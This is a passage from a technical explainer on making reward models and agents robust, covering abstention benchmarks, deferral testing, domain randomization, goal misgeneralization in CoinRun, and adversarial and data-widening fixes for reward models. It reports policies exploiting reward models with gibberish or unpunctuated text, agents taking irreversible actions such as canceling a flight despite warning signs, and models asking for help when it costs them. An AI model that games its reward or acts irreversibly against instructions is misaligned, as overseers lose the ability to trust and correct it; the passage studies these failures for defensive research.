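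*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, one version was safe to carry out and the other had a single change that meant the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. An agent passes a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so always acting and always refusing both score zero. An agent that acts at random with probability p passes p(1 − p) of pairs on average, which is at most 25%.

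The best model's pass rate was 59.5%. On average, the models acted correctly in 80.6% of the safe versions but held back correctly in only 59.1% of the others. Seven models canceled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it were contradictory. When a problem appeared only during the task, 74% of failures came after the agent had received the warning sign from one of its tools. A detector that only alerted the agent would not have prevented these failures, because the agent went ahead despite having the information.

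Some models make the opposite mistake and ask for help too often. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) tested seven models that could consult an expert. When waiting for the expert carried a 0.8-point penalty, asking was never worthwhile, but the models still asked on 20.3% to 96.2% of questions. Introducing a small penalty raised four models' rate of asking by 12 to 14 percentage points. The models asked more often when they were less confident, so their confidence was still a useful signal. An engineer can use that signal in a separate program that applies the cost rule for deferral, instead of leaving the decision to the model.

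Developers have since released stronger models than those tested on the first two of these benchmarks, so the exact scores may be out of date. The paired tasks and the separate counts of missed and unnecessary questions are still useful for testing newer models.

### A test protocol

These experiments suggest a procedure for testing any system that asks for help:

1. Run the system at many thresholds, from never asking to always asking, and plot its performance against the measured ask rate. A single threshold can make a method look good only because it asks more often than its rival.
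2. Add a line for random asking at the same rates, using the same test cases. If the detector's line isn't above it, the detector adds nothing.
3. If there is enough data, train a helper on some of the test cases, evaluate it on others, and add its results. A large gap between it and the detector means that better timing could still improve performance. A small gap suggests that the person or model giving help is the limiting factor.
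4. For each case in which the system would have failed alone, record when it first asked and when it made the mistake. In CoinRun, the mistake is passing the coin. For an agent with tools, it is the first action that nobody can undo.
5. Include matched cases in which the system should act without asking, so that unnecessary questions count against it.

The fourth step can change the conclusion. Suppose a system would fail in 100 cases without help. It asks for help before the mistake in 15 of them, after the mistake in 70, and never in the other 15. It asks in 85% of the cases where it needs help, but a person could have prevented at most 15 of the failures. Asking at random might do better with fewer questions.

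The test also needs enough cases to tell the lines apart. If about 70% of cases succeed, 1,000 cases for each method give a standard error of about 2 percentage points for the difference between the two methods' success rates. Testing both methods on the same cases usually reduces this error.

The experiments with games and agents all tested policies, not reward models. A reward model's performance would be its accuracy on comparisons or, better, the quality of the policy trained on its scores. Xu and colleagues included the random control when they sent uncertain comparisons to a stronger judge, but they did not measure timing. In reinforcement learning, a request for help comes in time if the answer arrives before an update rewards the bad response, so a detector that flags an exploit only after it has become common is too late. To measure timing, an engineer could take exploits that people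 found in an earlier run, find the first update in which each one appeared, and count how many updates passed before the detector flagged it.

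## Widening the training data

Widening the training data removes some of the reward model's errors by training it on inputs it would otherwise first encounter in deployment. Asking humans for help and lowering uncertain rewards both leave the errors in place. Outlier exposure also uses unusual inputs, but it trains a network to be unsure about them rather than to judge them correctly. To widen the data, engineers have to decide what to vary, how much variation is enough and where the labels will come from.

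### Domain randomization

Engineers often train robots in a simulator because it is fast and nothing breaks, but simulated images never quite match real camera images. Domain randomization varies the features of the simulation that shouldn't affect the answer, enough that real images look like one more variation to the network. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) used it to train networks that find an object's position on a table from a single camera image.

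Their simulated images were not realistic. Every image had new textures for the objects, table, floor, background and robot, made from random flat colors, gradients and checker patterns. The researchers also varied the objects' positions, the lights, and the camera's position, angle and field of view, and included up to ten irrelevant objects.

*Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) expresses the idea as a loss. An image o(x, e) depends on relevant properties x, such as the object's position, and irrelevant properties e, such as its texture. With y as the correct answer and ℓ as the error on one image:

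loss = average over x and e of ℓ(o(x, e), y)

If y doesn't depend on e, minimizing this loss favors predictions that ignore e.

Tobin and colleagues tested their networks on 480 webcam images of eight simple shapes. The average error was about 1.5 cm, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm on simulated images. A robot that used two of the networks picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts. Another network learned to find a can of Spam among geometric shapes. With that network, the robot picked out the can in 9 of 10 attempts from among food packages that were not in its training data.

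Leaving out one kind of variation in training mostly hurt performance on the matching kind of change. When the training images contained no irrelevant objects, the error on real images with such objects rose from 1.8 to 7.2 cm, but the error on images of a single object hardly changed. With 10,000 training images, accuracy fell sharply if they used fewer than 1,000 textures. The researchers kept the table's height fixed in the simulator, so the networks were never trained on a table at a different height.

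Domain randomization also requires some knowledge of the real system. According to *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021), engineers usually calibrate the simulator first, so that the range of random variations around it includes the real system.

For a reward model, x might be the content of a response and e its formatting. An engineer could rewrite each response in several formats and keep the original label y. But people sometimes prefer a list to a paragraph for good reasons. In those cases y depends on e, and the procedure would train the reward model to ignore something people care about.

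### How much variation CoinRun agents needed

In the CoinRun experiments on asking for help, the agent ignored the coin because it had been at the right-hand end of every training level. Langosco, Koch and colleagues had earlier tested whether different training levels would prevent this (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2022).

Their agents trained on 100,000 generated levels with different layouts, obstacles and enemies. This variety taught the agents to get through new levels but not to look for the coin, because the coin's position never changed. When 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agents missed the coin far less often in the test levels. Placing it randomly in more levels reduced the misses further.

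An agent that runs to the right will hit many coins by accident, so its miss rate should be compared with a baseline. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) reports this comparison on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. An agent trained only with coins at the end of the level missed the coin in 40.9% of the levels, and a simple policy that always moved right missed it in 44.5%.

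Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and varied how far from the end of the level the coin could be during training. Agents learned to collect coins anywhere in the level even when all their training coins were in the last 20% of it. The results are averages over ten training runs, each tested on 1,000 levels.

Other tasks needed more variation. Langosco and colleagues trained agents in mazes with a piece of cheese in the upper right corner, then enlarged the area where the cheese could appear. The agents kept relying on location until the area was quite large.

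*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why a small share of informative levels may not be enough. Suppose each level's reward lies between 0 and 1, and a share α of the levels distinguishes the intended goal from some simpler one. An agent that pursues the simpler goal loses at most α in average reward. If training stops within ε of the best possible average, and α is no larger than ε, the agent may have learned the wrong goal. For example, if informative levels make up 2% of training, an agent that ignores the coin loses at most 0.02 in average reward.

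In their own experiments, ordinary randomization needed about 10% informative levels in two maze games and about 1% in a third, so the 2% that worked in CoinRun is not a general rule.

They also tested methods that choose training levels by regret, which is how far an agent's reward in a level falls below the best possible reward there. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is out of the corner, so these methods train it on those levels more often. In the game with the cheese in the corner, every regret-based method worked when 1% of the levels were informative, and some worked with fewer.

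Choosing levels by regret can't make informative levels more common if they never occur, unless the method can also create new levels. One version of this approach also did worse than ordinary randomization in a game with keys and chests, because it estimated the best possible reward from the agent's own attempts, which rarely succeeded in the informative levels.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward is correct in the rare levels, as it was in CoinRun, where the game awarded points for the coin. A reward model has no such source of correct answers, so widening its training data requires new labels as well as new inputs.

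### Choosing comparisons that separate two explanations

Shah and colleagues give a small example with a learned reward. An assistant learns a traveler's taste in flights from her past choices, using one weight each for cost, number of stops and flying at night. Her true weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she likes cheap flights, dislikes night flights, and dislikes stops most. In both recorded choices, she took a nonstop night flight over flights with a stop.

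Weights of 1, −5 and 2 fit those choices equally well. An assistant that learned these weights would favor expensive flights and night flights, so it would book the worst option the next time several nonstop flights were available.

More choices of the same kind might never correct this, but one choice between two nonstop flights could. Suppose a daytime flight costs 4 and a night flight costs 8. The true weights give them scores of −4 and −11, so the traveler would choose the daytime flight. The learned weights give them scores of 4 and 10, so they predict that the traveler would choose the night flight.

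The same applies to larger reward models. If the better response in every comparison is also the longer one, even a million comparisons can't teach a model to distinguish quality from length, but a few hundred in which the shorter response is better might. It is hard to know which comparisons to collect, and engineers have several ways to look for them.

### Feedback on the current policy's responses

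The most direct way to widen the training data is to label what the policy currently produces. In online feedback, engineers sample responses from the policy during reinforcement learning, have people compare them, add the comparisons to the dataset, update the reward model and continue training. Repeating this keeps the labels current as the policy changes. The Atari agents trained this way avoided the persistent reward hacking that appeared when Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward model.

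Random sampling finds an exploit only after it is fairly common. If 1% of the policy's responses exploit the reward model, a sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one. If only 0.05% do, engineers need about 6,000 responses for a 95% chance of finding one, and one example may not be enough to correct the reward model. Sampling the highest-scoring responses would find exploits sooner, though engineers still need a random sample to estimate how common they are.

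Online feedback also covers only the situations that the policy reaches during training. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) shows this with a navigation task. The agent moves around a square with a goal region toward the lower left and a trap toward the upper right. In training it starts in the lower left corner, so it seldom goes near the trap. In the test it starts in the upper right corner and has to get around the trap to reach the goal.

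A reward model trained on online feedback, meaning feedback about the current policy's behavior, did not learn to recognize any unsafe positions. When tested from a different starting point, agents that used this model never succeeded, and 75% of them ended up in the trap. From the original starting point, online feedback did as well as or better than the researchers' proposed method, so it is a strong choice when training and use involve the same situations.

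### Synthetic queries

Reddy and colleagues' own method asks people about behavior that has never happened. It works as follows:

1. A generative model learns from recorded behavior which situations are realistic and what follows from each action.
2. An ensemble of four networks learns to classify each step as good, neutral or unsafe. In the navigation task these classes have rewards of 1, 0 and −10.
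3. The system searches for an imaginary sequence of steps that would be useful to label.
4. A user labels the steps, the ensemble trains on the new labels, and the process repeats.

The search in the third step maximizes:

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

Here τ is the sequence, J measures how useful its labels would be, and p is its probability under the generative model. A larger λ makes the sequence more realistic. The method uses four versions of J, which favor high uncertainty, high predicted reward, low predicted reward and novelty, respectively.

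Having a user label sequences with high predicted reward can expose false high scores before an agent learns to exploit them. In the navigation task, the first labels came from demonstrations that moved up and to the right toward the goal. The reward model extrapolated high reward to movement farther in that direction, so the first sequences with high predicted reward ended in the far upper right corner. The user labeled them neutral, which corrected the error.

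With these queries, the reward model classified every unsafe position correctly, and the agent never entered the trap. Reddy and colleagues report that their method's final performance was at least twice that of the baselines across their three tasks, which also included recognizing handwritten digits and driving a simulated race car.

The results call for some caution because a program with access to the true reward replaced the user, and each result comes from three training runs. The researchers designed the navigation task so that the other methods could rarely reach the trap, while their own method could ask about any position. In the digit task, the reward model's starting data covered only the digits 5 to 9 and the test used 0 to 4, but the generative model had already trained on all ten digits.

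The experiments also don't show that queries with high predicted reward were essential. When the researchers left out one type of query at a time, performance in the navigation task fell only when they left out the uncertainty queries. In the racing game, leaving out queries with low predicted reward hurt performance most, because the car rarely left the road during ordinary driving and the model needed examples of it doing so. The most important type of query differed between the two tasks, which is a reason to use several types.

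Realism mattered in the racing game too, where the method did best when every sequence followed the learned dynamics, because people can't usefully label a series of images that makes no sense. Realism would also matter for text. A search for high scores may return gibberish, which is easy to reject, but the reward model may not learn much about persuasive falsehoods from those labels.

### Adversarial training

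For language models, the policy itself can generate the queries. The attacking policy from *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, described earlier, does this by searching for responses that divide two reward models. With r₁ as the score from the reward model under attack and r₂ as the score from the other, the attacker's reward is:

r₁ − λr₂ if r₁ exceeds the average score of the starting policy's responses to that prompt

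r₁ − C otherwise

The constant C makes the second case worth less than the first, so the attacker has to start by finding responses that score well. The researchers then keep only responses on which the reward models' disagreement is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for the starting policy.

They tested the attack on three leading reward models of the time. Human judges looked at about 50 pairs for each model:

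| Reward model | Attacks confirmed by human judges | Example of a response it scored too highly |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | Repeats the prompt |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | Has gibberish in the middle of a long text |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | Has no punctuation |

The errors differed between models, and most attacks on one model did not work on another. A reward model with 340 billion parameters was still easy to fool, so size alone did not prevent these errors.

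To repair a reward model, the researchers paired each attacking response with a good response from the starting policy and labeled the attacking response worse. This needed no new human labels. They added about 1,000 of these pairs to the original data, trained a new reward model from scratch, and repeated the attack. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

A policy trained with the repaired reward model kept improving on its starting point for two to three times as many training steps as one trained with an ordinary reward model. The best quality it reached was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was protection against later decline. Accuracy on RewardBench rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%. The full procedure took 672 GPU hours instead of 224.

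Adding far more than 1,000 attacking responses made the final policy worse, perhaps because the responses were too similar to one another. Human judges did not confirm about a fifth of the automatically labeled attacks for the two Nemotron models, so training on such pairs without checking them would add some wrong labels. If the unusual response is the worse one in every new pair, the reward model may also learn to reject unusual responses in general, including good ones. Having people label a sample of the pairs would reveal both problems.

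The attack finds only errors on which the two reward models disagree, and choosing a second model with different errors can be difficult. Liu, Zeng and colleagues found in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) that 16 of the 20 highest-ranked open models on RewardBench used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or had very similar training data. This also weakens the case for building a detector from several public reward models, unless an engineer first checks how the developers trained them.

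A simpler kind of augmentation, called RRM, uses existing responses. It compares a response to one prompt with random responses to other prompts, so the reward model has to take the prompt into account. The researchers who developed the adversarial method tested versions of RRM that made the dataset two to five times as large. RRM was competitive, although adversarial training gave more stable results, and engineers can combine the two. RRM takes fewer resources but covers only one kind of error. Its examples would not include an answer that is on topic but false.

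### Larger preference datasets

Liu, Zeng and colleagues tried to improve reward models mainly by collecting more and better comparisons. They gathered 40 million from over 40 kinds of public sources and trained on 26 million of them. The earlier Skywork models had used about 80,000.

The first stage produced about a million comparisons in eight rounds. In each round, the researchers trained a reward model and tested it on comparisons that people had checked carefully, with search engines and other tools. They then looked for new comparisons similar to those that the model had misjudged or was unsure about. With p as the probability that the model gave to the correct preference, the number of similar comparisons to retrieve was:

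k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5

k = 8(1 − p), rounded up, if p > 0.5

Each comparison that the model got wrong led to eight new ones, each that it got right with 60% confidence led to four, and each that it got right with 90% confidence led to one. Several language models labeled the new comparisons, and their instructions included similar examples labeled by humans.

The second stage involved no people. The best reward model from the first stage and another trained only on human-checked data helped select from tens of millions of further comparisons. This made the dataset much larger, but if both models make the same error, the filter may keep comparisons that reinforce it.

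RM-Bench is useful for testing whether this removed the problem, because it varies style separately from quality. According to *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), it has 1,327 prompts, each with three better and three worse responses, which makes nine comparisons per prompt. Style favors the better response in the easy comparisons and the worse one in the hard comparisons. A reward model that mostly follows style will therefore do well on the easy comparisons and score below 50% on the hard ones.

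*Patterning in Practice* (2026) gives recent scores for each level of difficulty:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on the earlier Skywork data | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 0.6 billion parameters | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 1.7 billion | 93.0% | 83.4% | 59.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 4 billion | 92.1% | 84.7% | 67.9% |
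| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |

The smallest model trained on the larger dataset beat the 9-billion-parameter model trained on the earlier one by 12 points on the hard part. The larger dataset may not explain the whole difference, because the two models started from different language models, but a larger network clearly isn't the cause. Among the models trained on the larger dataset, size helped most on the hard part.

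Scale has reduced the effect of style on reward models' scores but hasn't removed it. The 8-billion-parameter model still gets 30% of the hard comparisons wrong, compared with 8% of the easy ones. RM-Bench also uses a fixed set of responses, whereas training a policy against the reward model would push the policy toward responses that the model wrongly scores highly. Accuracy of 70% on the hard comparisons therefore doesn't guarantee 70% during reinforcement learning.

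*Patterning in Practice* also tested a method for removing such biases from the 9-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on the hard part rose from 42.4% to 52.6%, but accuracy on the easy part fell from 87.6% to 82.0%, so the average over all three parts improved by less than two points. One would expect these changes if the model relied less on style as evidence. Whether that is an improvement depends on how often style and quality agree in the responses the model will score.

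### Turning deferred cases into training data

When a detector defers a comparison to a reviewer, engineers can use the reviewer's answer as a new label to widen the training data. This is a form of active learning, in which a system chooses the examples for people to label. A method from the ICLR 2025 Workshop on Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment uses an energy-based unfamiliarity score to flag comparisons that the reward model may have misjudged. An oracle, meaning a source assumed to be correct, gives feedback on these comparisons, which is used to update both the reward model and the policy. Its developers report better results on RewardBench for the reward model and on a set of general language tasks for the policy.

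The choice of score limits what such a method can learn. The energy score that LeVine and colleagues tested treats a pair with a very high reward as familiar. A detector with that weakness will send few exploits to the reviewers, so the new training data will contain few of them.

When unfamiliar inputs are rare, most of the flagged cases that humans label will be familiar ones. Those labels are still useful because the reward model also makes mistakes on familiar inputs.

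Flagged cases are not a representative sample. Suppose a detector flags 100 comparisons between a Spanish response and an English one, and reviewers reject the Spanish response in 90 of them because it exploits the reward model. A reward model trained on these labels may learn that Spanish responses are bad. Adding comparisons between two Spanish responses would prevent this, because language can't predict which of the two reviewers will reject. Engineers should also include the randomly selected unflagged cases that reviewers check, since those can contain errors that the detector missed.

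After retraining, engineers have to refit the detector, or it will go on flagging inputs that the reward model has now trained on. In the earlier two-feature example of the Gaussian-process layer, all 100 training comparisons lay in one direction, and an input in the other direction had an uncertainty of 1.41. If reviewers label 100 comparisons in the second direction and the model still gives each a probability of 0.5, refitting raises the matching entry in the matrix from 1 to 26 and lowers the uncertainty to 1.02.

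Retraining can also change the network's internal states. The average and covariance used to compute a Mahalanobis distance then describe the old network's states, so the distances are a poor measure of how unusual an input is to the new one. In an ensemble, engineers should train every member on the new labels. If they update only one, its disagreement with the others may come only from the extra data it has seen.

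The threshold needs to be recalibrated after retraining, even if the detector's formula stays the same. In the earlier example with normally distributed scores, a threshold of 1.64 flagged 5% of familiar inputs. If retraining raises all the scores by 0.5, the same threshold flags about 13% of them. If retraining lowers all the scores by 0.5, the threshold flags under 2% of familiar inputs, and it misses 20% of the unfamiliar inputs whose scores averaged 3 before retraining, up from 9%.

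The new calibration set should include the kinds of input just added to the training data, but not the exact comparisons used for training, which would probably look more familiar than new ones of the same kind. Before each round of training, an engineer can set aside a random tenth of the reviewed cases for calibration. Engineers should also remeasure reviewers' error rates and the reward model's accuracy on flagged cases, because the best reason to defer a type of case may no longer apply.

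### The case against relying on widening

Engineers can't list every relevant case in advance, which Shah and colleagues call a core difficulty of using more diverse training data. In CoinRun, for example, the people who moved the coin already knew that its position was the problem. Someone who didn't know could have added thousands of new obstacles, backgrounds and enemies without fixing it.

Even for a very simple task, the examples given to a model can have a gap that is obvious only afterward. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten example conversations in which a computer asks for the values of unknown variables and then evaluates an expression. Every example had exactly two unknowns. The model handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, it asked for the value of 6. An example without unknowns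 would be easy to add, but someone would first have to realize it was needed.

Many features of the world stay the same throughout training, and it is hard to know which of them a model depends on. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic to arrange meetings with friends. It might learn to book restaurants, because its user always wanted that and nobody would have thought to include training examples set during a pandemic.

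Labeling also takes a lot of time. At three minutes each, reviewers would need 1.3 million hours to label 26 million comparisons. This is why the Skywork team relied mostly on language models and automatic selection, which cost less but may make the same errors as the reward model. Covering combinations of features multiplies the number of labels needed. Twenty subjects, ten languages, five formats and four lengths make 4,000 combinations, and labeling 100 comparisons for each would take 20,000 hours.

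A stronger policy also reaches situations a weaker one never produced. Shah and colleagues showed this in a small game in which an agent collects apples and picks up shields against monsters. Monsters are nearly always present during the first 25 steps, and an agent trained only on games of that length learned to value shields highly. In longer games, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields it no longer needed. Agents trained on 100-step games did not make this mistake.

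Learning from new experience may correct such a problem too late. In another of their games, an agent earned reward by cutting down trees, which grew back more slowly when few were left. As the agent got better at cutting, it usually destroyed nearly all the trees. It learned to leave some standing only after a long period with almost no reward. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the trees never recovered. Online feedback would have the same weakness if a policy's first serious mistake were irreversible.

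### Generalization without full coverage

A reward model can judge a case correctly without having seen it in training. Tobin and colleagues' network ignored food packages that had never appeared in its training images, and agents trained with coins in the last fifth of the level learned to find coins everywhere. The training data only has to make the intended rule easier to learn than any plausible wrong rule. One well-chosen comparison did that in the flight example, so the number of labels needed may depend more on how many plausible wrong rules there are than on how many inputs are possible.

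Armstrong and colleagues developed a method that first learned from ordinary CoinRun levels, with the coin at the end. It then recorded data from 50 new levels with randomly placed coins, without receiving any reward. It produced two possible explanations of the original rewards, that they were for reaching the coin or for reaching the end of the level. A person could then choose the right explanation by looking at one image for each. After further training in the new levels with the chosen reward, the agent got the coin in 71.7% of test levels, compared with 59.1% for the ordinary agent. An agent that pursued the average of both explanations, without a human choosing between them, got it in 65.4%.

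This result is evidence that a little human feedback can be enough if people are asked the right question. The method needed fewer labels, but it still needed new inputs, in this case the new levels. It is also proprietary and was tested on a single game with only two explanations to choose from. For a language reward model, there may be thousands of plausible wrong rules, and a person can't choose among them by looking at two examples.

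A reward model also has to be more reliable under optimization than ordinary generalization requires, because a policy can learn to produce the few responses that the model still misjudges after its training data is widened. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* gives some reason for optimism, because adding 1,000 pairs per round was enough to stop its attack after two rounds, though a different attack might still succeed.

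Before deciding how much more data to buy, engineers can test the reward model as they would a detector trained on outliers, by leaving one type of input out of training and measuring accuracy on it. If accuracy is close to that on familiar data, more labels of that type will add little. If it is much lower, the reward model probably needs examples of that type, and it may have similar gaps on other types that nobody has thought to test.
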